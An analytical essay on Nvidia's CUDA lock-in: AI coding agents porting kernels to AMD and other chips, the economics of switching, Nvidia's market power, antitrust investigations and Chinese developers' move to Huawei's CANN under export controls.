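Serving a language model has two stages. In the first, prompt processing, the model reads the user's text and can handle thousands of words together, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. In the second, the model writes the answer one word or part of a word at a time, which depends mainly on memory speed and needs differently tuned kernels. Companies increasingly run the two stages on separate groups of chips, so a port of the first stage could be useful on its own, though a complete port needs both.

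The comparison with 6 to 12 months may therefore be uneven. IT之家's *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU，英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战* (2026) describes that figure as the usual time to get inference working on a new platform, which would include the second stage. If prompt processing is a third of that work, the fair comparison would be two to four months against three days, which is still at least 20 times as fast.

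In July 2026 AMD announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic would install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 series chips, starting in the first half of 2027. The two companies also agreed to use Claude to speed up work on AMD's ROCm software. Both therefore gain if people believe that Claude can replace CUDA engineers. But Anthropic also plans to run its own products on these chips, which would be a costly commitment if the software didn't work.

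According to Shan and colleagues, Brown had already described by July giving Claude the goal of getting Anthropic's inference software running on AMD hardware over a weekend. This sounds like the same work, so stronger models may do it better now. They will have to redo much of it, because the MI455X that Anthropic is buying uses a completely different instruction set from the MI355X and needs its own kernels. The instruction set of Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, is very similar to the current one.

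SemiAnalysis provides evidence from outside AMD and Nvidia. Its team, which it puts at 2.5 engineers, uses agents to get new models running on both companies' chips on the day the models are released. With some human guidance, the agents download a recipe, start the tests, trace errors to their source and often write the fix. The maintainers of widely used inference programs have accepted several of these fixes, including one that let AMD's older chips store a new model's working data in 8 bits. Shan and colleagues say that a team this small could not have worked this fast three to six months earlier. But the team started from software that already ran on AMD's chips, and fixing a bug is usually easier than writing a full set of kernels.

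### Ten hours for d-Matrix

凤凰网科技 reports that Jeremy Nixon, a former Google Brain researcher who founded the start-up Infinity, told Business Insider that Infinity's agents rebuilt a CUDA-like set of software for the chip start-up d-Matrix in 10 hours. Nixon considers this proof that one of Nvidia's main defences is failing.

The claim is hard to assess without knowing which operations the software supports and how fast it runs real models. A compiler, a way to launch kernels and a few dozen basic operations might reasonably count as "CUDA-like". Nvidia's package also includes libraries its engineers have tuned for nearly two decades, debugging tools, and software that lets thousands of chips work together. Infinity may have built a good starting point in 10 hours, which would be valuable to a small company, but this does not show that d-Matrix's customers can stop using CUDA.

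快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言* (2026) reports that Andrew Dieckman, who runs AMD's data-centre GPU business, says he hardly discusses CUDA with many of AMD's customers any more. He says this is because they work with inference software that hides the chip's own commands, and because agents began helping them tune their programs for AMD in 2026. The article points out that AMD has a commercial interest in making this claim, and that buyers spending hundreds of millions of dollars may prefer proven equipment to cheaper equipment. Companies that depend heavily on CUDA are also less likely to be among the customers Dieckman talks to.

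DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says coding agents and the TileLang language have made AI software easier to write. He has less obvious reason to favour one American chip maker over another, but DeepSeek does need alternatives to Nvidia. Better code alone would probably not have saved DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei's chips.

### Nvidia's agents

Nvidia quickly adopted the same methods. In February 2025 its engineers combined DeepSeek-R1 with a program that checked each kernel and wrote a new prompt. With 15 minutes per task, the system produced correct kernels for all of KernelBench's single operations and 96% of its sequences of operations. The agent that beat FlashAttention-4 worked for seven days without human help and surpassed that kernel in the same month that outside researchers published it. Nvidia's Ankit Patel told Business Insider that the company uses coding agents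 to develop CUDA faster and test it on a larger scale.

Testing may become Nvidia's stronger advantage. Xu Bing, who sold a chip software company to Nvidia and left in April 2026 to found another, INT21, argues that agents can produce a lot of code quickly but that checking it is the main bottleneck. Xu thinks CUDA has the best tools for checking code and expects them to be the next thing that protects CUDA's position. Whether agents weaken CUDA will then depend on whether rivals catch up faster than Nvidia moves into new areas.

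Agents also need chips to test their code on. According to Shan and colleagues, an AMD engineer working on software for many connected GPUs used to need a couple of servers, but can now run dozens of agents that each need GPUs. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355X chips for its developers in July and planned 6,000 more MI325X and MI355X chips later in the year. Even so, it would have less than a tenth of the stable capacity Nvidia keeps for its own developers. AMD also moved chips away from the team that tests the inference program vLLM, and the team's progress went backwards. Agents make Nvidia's larger supply of GPUs more valuable, even as they reduce the value of its larger engineering staff.

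Chris Lattner thinks the excitement about agents has some basis but is greatly exaggerated. He describes the improvement as gradual and considers tuning code harder than writing it. Lattner has a commercial interest in this view, because the portable software made by his company, Modular, would have fewer customers if agents could cheaply write separate code for every chip. But his view is consistent with SemiAnalysis's experience that testing takes much of the effort.

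Some of Nvidia's advantages depend on hardware as well as code. IT之家 mentions NCCL, Nvidia's library for moving data between GPUs, which works closely with the company's own network hardware. An AI agent can write a replacement library for another network, but it cannot make that network faster.

### Do models know CUDA best?

Language models learn to program largely from public code, and most public GPU code is for CUDA. They might therefore write better kernels for Nvidia's chips than for other companies' chips, which would reinforce Nvidia's lead. The little direct evidence from 2025 supports this. MultiKernelBench, a set of 285 tasks published that July, tested seven leading models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's AI chips. The models did worse on the platforms they had likely seen less often in training.

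CUDA, however, makes up only about 0.07% of The Stack, a large collection of public code, according to *AutoSci*. Lattner argues that agents have few good examples of chip software to learn from because only a small number of specialists write it. Companies can make up for this by training models on their own code, or by having them write kernels and rewarding those that pass tests. Training on tests may also favour Nvidia, since KernelBench runs only on its GPUs and developers train models on the tests they have.

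AMD's open-source software gives it a different advantage, because when an AMD kernel fails, an agent can read the underlying code to find out why. Shan and colleagues think this puts AMD in a better position for work with agents. AMD has also made its MI455X chip more like Nvidia's chips. It runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's do, and copies data into fast memory with a circuit almost identical to one in the H100. Much of what a model has learned from CUDA should therefore apply to the MI455X.

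Mythos's work on the MI355X suggests that by 2026 the best models could write nearly all the AMD GPU kernels needed for at least one demanding task. HIP's similarity to CUDA probably helped. A chip such as d-Matrix's, with its own design and very little public code, would be a harder test.

### What cheaper ports change

In the earlier example, moving to a rival's chips cost $50 million and saved 20%, so only buyers with more than $250 million to spend could gain. Suppose, hypothetically, that $30 million of this paid for writing code and $20 million for testing and tuning it. The effect of agents depends heavily on the second part:

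| Who does the work | Writing | Testing and tuning | Total | Budget needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| Agents write, engineers test | $0.3 million | $20 million | $20.3 million | $102 million |
| Agents also halve the testing | $0.3 million | $10 million | $10.3 million | $52 million |
| Agents do nearly everything | $0.3 million | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

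In the second row, agents make writing code 100 times cheaper, but the whole port costs only 59% less. Medium-sized companies could change chips if agents also cut the cost of testing. A small laboratory would need costs close to those in the last row.

Nvidia can raise the threshold again by improving its own software. If its agents make the buyer's programs 20% faster on Nvidia's chips while the rival's software stays the same, the saving from switching drops from 20% to 4%. To recover the cost of a $10.3 million port, the buyer then needs a budget of about $258 million, slightly more than before anyone used agents. If agents speed up both companies' software equally, the saving stays at 20% and the rival gains from the cheaper port.

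Software companies can also afford to support chips with fewer users. For the game with 100,000 sales, a $150,000 port needed 7.5% of buyers to have the second kind of hardware, while a $1,500 port would need 0.075%. A new chip could get software before it had many users, which would weaken the feedback loop at the point where Rendition, OpenCL and the first Trainium struggled. The developer would still have to buy or rent the chip to test each new version, and for a very small market that could cost more than the port.

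Agents help a rival less if it hopes to lock in customers the way Nvidia did with CUDA. A company that can move its software to AMD's chips in days can presumably move it back to Nvidia's, or on to Google's, almost as fast. AMD would then have to win those customers again with each new generation of chips.

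## Nvidia's market power, competition law and export controls, 2023 to 2026

AI agents and shared frameworks have made it easier to leave CUDA, but Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026. It reported sales of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, compared with 49% in 3dfx's best year.

Competition authorities in the United States, Europe and China have been looking into how Nvidia sells its chips and into its acquisitions. US export controls have meanwhile made it hard for Chinese companies to get those chips, so some have had to leave CUDA.

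### What share of AI computing does Nvidia have?

Estimates of Nvidia's market share vary with which chips are counted and how. The research firm IoT Analytics put Nvidia's share of revenue from data-centre GPUs at about 92% in 2024. That figure excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which are not GPUs. The research group Epoch AI included those chips in a January 2026 estimate and put Nvidia's share of total computing capacity at a little over 60%. The market researcher IDC counted units in China in 2025 and found that Nvidia had supplied about 55% of some 4 million AI cards, Huawei about 20% and AMD 4%. A unit count gives weak and powerful chips equal weight, so Huawei's share of computing capacity was probably lower.

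Sales are also hard to compare, because each company reports a different mixture of products:

| Company | Figure | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $107.6 billion | Quarter to October 2026 | AI chips, networking and complete systems |
| Nvidia | $51.2 billion | Quarter to October 2025 | The same |
| Broadcom | $6.5 billion | Quarter to early November 2025 | Chips designed with customers, including Google's TPUs, and network chips |
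| AMD | $4.3 billion | Quarter to September 2025 | GPUs and ordinary server processors |
| Amazon | Over $10 billion a year | February 2026 | Trainium and Graviton |
| Huawei | About 812,000 AI chips | 2025, China only | Units, not revenue |

Google does not publish its TPU sales, and most of its TPUs never appear in sales figures because Google uses them itself. In autumn 2025, Nvidia's data-centre business was about 12 times the size of AMD's. The rivals have grown since then, but Nvidia's quarterly sales rose by $56 billion in a year, so it is clearly not losing many customers.

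Nvidia's data-centre revenue has grown faster outside the largest cloud companies. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), those companies accounted for $60.1 billion of the latest data-centre revenue. Smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses accounted for $47.5 billion, 195% more than a year earlier. These figures imply that a year earlier the largest cloud companies accounted for about $35 billion and the other customers for about $16 billion, so sales to the largest companies rose by about 71%.

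The split by customer is only weak evidence of lock-in. It is what one would expect if software mainly locks in smaller buyers, but smaller AI clouds also rent much of their capacity to big AI companies, and Nvidia has helped some of these clouds pay for its chips.

### How much of the margin can CUDA explain?

A buyer who can port its software will pay a higher price for Nvidia's chips only up to the cost of the port. Suppose that a chip sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to make, roughly Nvidia's current margin, and that a port costs $50 million, as in the earlier examples. Spread over the chips that each buyer needs, the port comes to:

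| Chips needed | Port cost per chip |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,000 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 |
| 500,000 | $100 |

The smallest buyer would stay with Nvidia even if a rival gave its chips away. The largest buyer would save money by switching to an equally good chip that was $101 cheaper, so its own switching costs explain almost none of Nvidia's $30,000 profit per chip. Even a permanent team costing $200 million a year would add only $400 per chip for each year the chips were in use.

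CUDA can still affect the largest buyers through their customers. A cloud company that ports its own programs to a new chip cannot make thousands of customers do the same, as Amazon found when customers passed over the first Trainium. Some of the $60.1 billion therefore reflected demand from cloud customers who wanted CUDA. Most of the demand for chips that Meta or Google uses for its own products must have another explanation.

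The most obvious explanation for why buyers stay with Nvidia is that its chips are faster. Meta found AMD's MI350X about equal to Nvidia's chips after tuning, but that was for one kind of model, and Nvidia releases a new generation almost every year. If speed is what keeps buyers, they should leave within months of a rival offering the same computing work for less money, as Voodoo owners did in 1999.

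Networking between chips has become harder to separate from the chips themselves. Nvidia sells racks in which 72 GPUs exchange data almost as if they were one large chip, while most AMD systems sold before 2026 linked only eight at that speed. Large language models often need more than eight. A useful test would compare Nvidia and AMD systems on one model that fits on eight chips and another that needs 72. If Nvidia's advantage appears only with the larger model, the network is probably the cause, since CUDA should help with both. Nvidia's networking products brought in $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, nearly twice AMD's entire data-centre revenue.

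Nvidia may also sell more chips because it can get more of them made. An AI chip needs fast memory stacked beside it and a special packaging process, and most designers depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for the packaging. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Nvidia would take about 60% of TSMC's capacity for this process in 2026, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%. By October 2026 Nvidia had increased its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The larger sum would cover the cost of everything Nvidia sells for more than three years at the current rate.

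Data on rivals' unsold stock would help distinguish the two explanations. If rivals have unsold chips while customers wait for Nvidia's, buyers are avoiding the rivals, perhaps because of software. If rivals sell everything they can make, supply is limiting their sales. Google's description of demand for TPUs as "extraordinary" suggests the second, although companies have an incentive to describe demand for their products that way. Software and supply are also connected, because Nvidia can safely order years in advance only if it expects customers to stay.

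The effect of Nvidia's financing deals is the hardest part to judge from outside. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's arrangements to help AI cloud companies buy its chips could expose it to an antitrust suit. In one, Nvidia agreed in 2025 to pay for computing capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave could not sell to others, which lowers the risk for banks that lend to CoreWeave. Competitors make similar deals. AMD, for example, has offered OpenAI up to 160 million of its shares, almost free, if OpenAI buys enough AMD chips. One could compare buyers that received help with similar buyers that did not. If both groups choose Nvidia equally often, the help may have sped up Nvidia's sales but did not decide them.

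Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027. More expensive parts, a new product or pressure from competitors could each cause that, so only several quarters of lower margins would suggest that buyers are bargaining harder.

### What the authorities are investigating

French investigators searched Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into cloud computing. In June 2024 the French competition authority published an opinion on generative AI that described concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA, the only software fully compatible with the GPUs that AI developers needed. The opinion also mentioned Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and the risk of chip suppliers fixing prices, restricting supply or treating customers unequally. Such opinions survey a market and do not accuse any company of breaking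 the law.

The authority then opened a separate case on Nvidia. On 9 July 2026, the official in charge said the investigation was almost over but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The case was still open in late October. By then, Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue was more than seven times its autumn 2023 level.

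The US Justice Department began its inquiry under President Biden. The inquiry covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether Nvidia pressured buyers, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Press reports in 2024 had described complaints that Nvidia penalised customers who also bought competitors' chips. A cloud company that expects Nvidia to deliver late if it orders from AMD may stay with Nvidia even after porting all its software.

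The department has since looked at two of Nvidia's transactions. In one, Nvidia paid $20 billion to license technology from Groq, which designed inference chips and had its own compiler, and hired Groq's top executives without buying the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reported in September that officials were asking whether Nvidia had chosen this form to avoid a merger review.

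The other deal is Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, which the companies expect to complete in the first half of 2027. Officials want to know whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and harm rivals. This deal has more to do with lock-in than the Groq deal. Google measures TorchTPU by the Hugging Face models it can run, and Amazon works with Hugging Face on Trainium. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open, but it could keep that promise and still list its own software first on each model's page or assign fewer engineers to TPU support.

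Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, confirms that the broader investigation was continuing in October. Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor*, relays a November report that three Justice Department proceedings might affect Nvidia, one of them about competition.

ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) reported in December that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia, but the investigation concerns export controls.

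The European Commission has examined Nvidia mostly through merger reviews. In December 2024 it approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software shares out work among GPUs. It found that Nvidia probably dominated the market for data-centre GPUs, but that customers would still have other compatible software of this kind. Around the same time, its officials were asking companies whether Nvidia tied sales of GPUs to its networking products. No formal case against Nvidia appears to have followed. In December 2026, *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) described regulators on both sides of the Atlantic as investigating monopoly risks across the AI industry as a whole.

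China's case goes back to Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of the networking company Mellanox, the source of much of its current network technology. The Chinese regulator approved the deal in April 2020 with seven conditions, two of them secret. The five public ones cover bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and information protection, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal*. Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and keep its products compatible with those of competitors.

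The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and reached a preliminary finding nine months later that Nvidia had broken both the conditions and Chinese antitrust law. Nvidia says the findings relate to its compliance with US export controls, which required it to supply China with weaker products. *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post of 3 December 2026, says the regulator has not announced final findings. Nvidia has been able to apply since April 2026 to have the conditions lifted, but they remain in force until the regulator agrees.

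| Authority | Main complaints | Connection with CUDA | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Dependence on Nvidia, supply and contract terms | Named in the 2024 opinion | Near its end in July 2026, still open in October |
| US Justice Department | Pressure on buyers, stakes and acquisitions | Indirect, through Hugging Face | Open |
| European Commission | Tying GPUs to networking | Little | Informal questions, no known formal case |
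| China | Breach of the Mellanox conditions | Little, mainly supply and networking | Preliminary finding, no final decision |

### Remedies and the arguments over them

The most useful legal precedent is the US case against Microsoft. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that what amounts to an indirect network effect protected Windows from other operating systems. The court found Microsoft liable for defending its position with conduct such as restrictive contracts with computer makers and misleading information for Java developers, not for benefiting from the network effect. By that standard, threats to buyers might be enough for a case against Nvidia, but CUDA's popularity alone would not be.

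An interoperability remedy would require Nvidia to publish what other companies need to imitate CUDA. This could include a formal specification of the language, a description of the driver's undocumented functions, and the tests Nvidia uses to check its own versions. The makers of SCALE and ZLUDA would no longer have to work out much of this themselves. If Nvidia also had to announce changes in advance, AMD could prepare its own version before a new CUDA release.

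None of this would give AMD a fast kernel. Nvidia's compiled libraries would not help much, because they contain instructions for Nvidia's chips. Their source code would be more valuable, but a regulator that ordered Nvidia to share it would be taking the part that cost the most to write. Such orders are also hard to enforce. The European Commission ordered Microsoft in 2004 to give competitors technical information about its server software, and in 2008 it fined the company €899 million for charging too much for it.

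An authority could more easily strike out the licence term that forbids translating CUDA programs for other companies' chips. Nvidia would lose little, and the change might encourage a cloud company to offer translation as a service. It would make little difference to AMD, which Nvidia has never sued over HIP, or to people who write only in PyTorch.

Separate sale would let customers buy Nvidia's GPUs without its network equipment, at a reasonable price and without losing their place in the queue. This would address the complaints about bundling but do little about CUDA, which Nvidia already gives away. It could also make systems slower if the parts work better together, so an authority would have to distinguish technical links between the products from commercial conditions on their sale. The Justice Department could try to block the purchase of Hugging Face or ask for binding promises to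 treat other companies' chips equally.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that competition enforcement is necessary but not enough, and proposes adding interoperability rules and publicly funded research capacity. For GPUs, public money could pay for portable kernels that no chip maker has reason to write, especially for laboratories too small to port their own code.

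The case for action is that those smaller buyers can neither afford to port their software nor bargain with Nvidia. If Katz and Shapiro are right, Nvidia also has little reason to offer compatibility voluntarily. Waiting would also do harm if Nvidia uses its profits to buy companies that might have competed with it.

On the other hand, Nvidia spent years building CUDA when hardly anyone wanted it, and might have invested less if it had expected to share the result. The same applies to the libraries it writes for each new chip. Google and AMD are also winning large customers without help from a court. The French case has lasted more than three years, and a remedy designed for the market of 2023 could easily arrive too late.

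The investment argument is strong against forcing Nvidia to give away its libraries. It is a much weaker defence of secret driver functions or the ban on translation, since Nvidia would still earn its money from chips. It does not justify punishing customers who buy from a competitor. If the complaints about pressure are true, stopping that pressure would probably do more for competition than any rule about CUDA, because the buyers best able to leave Nvidia also have the most to lose from a late delivery.

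### Leaving CUDA under export controls

In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with weaker versions, such as the H800 and later the H20, which ran the same CUDA programs. Chinese developers could therefore keep their software until 2025, when the United States restricted the H20. The US government later relaxed some of these limits, but by then China's government was discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027.

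Many Chinese users had to look for another API at about the same time, which is rare. In Farrell and Saloner's model, inertia comes from users' doubt about whether others will follow if they switch, and the US and Chinese governments largely removed that doubt. But the US export controls also cut Huawei off from the best chip factories, so a Chinese company that leaves CUDA usually has to accept a slower chip too.

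The main alternative is CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend AI chips. It includes a compiler, libraries and a language for kernels called Ascend C. The core of a kernel that adds two lists looks like this in outline:

```
for each piece of the lists:
    DataCopy(aLocal, a[start], 2048)
    DataCopy(bLocal, b[start], 2048)
    Add(cLocal, aLocal, bLocal, 2048)
    DataCopy(c[start], cLocal, 2048)
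```

The programmer cuts the lists into pieces that fit in the chip's fast memory, copies each piece in, adds all of it with one command and copies the result out, whereas in CUDA the programmer describes the work of one thread. A list of a million numbers needs 489 pieces, and the last holds only 576 numbers. The full program also has to make the chip copy one piece while it adds another. A converter that only changes names, as HIPIFY mostly does, cannot turn the CUDA version into this one. Moore Threads avoided the problem by copying CUDA's commands.

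PyTorch users can reach CANN through an adapter, so few need to write Ascend C, but they still depend on CANN's kernels. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that users found CANN unstable and hard to use, and that Huawei was sending engineers to customers' offices to help them move their code. This helped large customers, but Huawei could not do the same for every laboratory.

In August 2025 Huawei said it would open CANN to outside developers. The next month it promised to publish most of the code, and the compiler's interfaces, by the end of the year. It also said its next chips would support CUDA's thread-based style of programming as well as the older style. Judging by the llama.cpp downloads, CANN has users outside Huawei, but far fewer than CUDA.

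The results of moving to Chinese chips have varied a lot:

| Date | Company | Work on Huawei's chips | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | iFlytek | Training reasoning models | Efficiency rose from 20% to nearly 80% of Nvidia's within months |
| May 2025 | Huawei | Training a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 chips | Tuning raised speed from 18.9% to 30% of the chips' peak |
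| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Training | No successful run, according to the Financial Times |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek | Inference with V3.2-Exp | Software ready on the day of release |
| January 2026 | Zhipu | Training an image model | Entire training run completed on Ascend |

iFlytek and Huawei both measured their own work and had reason to present it well. But their figures, like Meta's on AMD's chips, suggest that a first port leaves a great deal of speed unused. Inference has again been easier than training.

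Most of the lost performance seems to come from the hardware. SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that Huawei's largest system needed 384 chips to provide about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, and used almost four times the electricity. Each Huawei chip thus had a little under a third of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. If a training program reached 40% of peak performance on Nvidia's chips and 30% on Huawei's, a lab would need about 3.2 times as many Huawei chips because of the hardware and 1.33 times as many again because of the lower efficiency, or about 4.3 times in all. Even if better software closed the efficiency gap, the lab would still need more than three Huawei chips for each Nvidia chip.

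Weaker chips do not always make training more expensive. Ant Group reported in 2025 that using lower-specification hardware had cut the cost of training on a trillion tokens by 20%, from 6.35 million to 5.08 million yuan. Bloomberg reported that the hardware included Chinese chips. The saving leaves out at least some of the engineers' time, and a lab racing to release a model may care more about finishing sooner than about saving money.

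Chinese companies could also keep using CUDA by renting Nvidia's chips in other countries. The United States restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

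That estimate combines the loss of CUDA with the loss of many fast chips, and losing the chips is probably the greater problem. Still, Chinese labs kept renting Nvidia's chips abroad for years after the first controls, so Huawei had not yet offered them an equal substitute.

If the rule works, more Chinese developers will have to write and tune code for domestic chips, which would strengthen CANN as early users strengthened CUDA. Huawei would not necessarily get all of that work, because it supplied only about half of the Chinese-made AI cards sold in 2025. Several other companies supplied the rest, with their own software. Unless the chipmakers agree on common tools such as TileLang, Chinese developers may have to port their code repeatedly, as PC game studios did in 1996.
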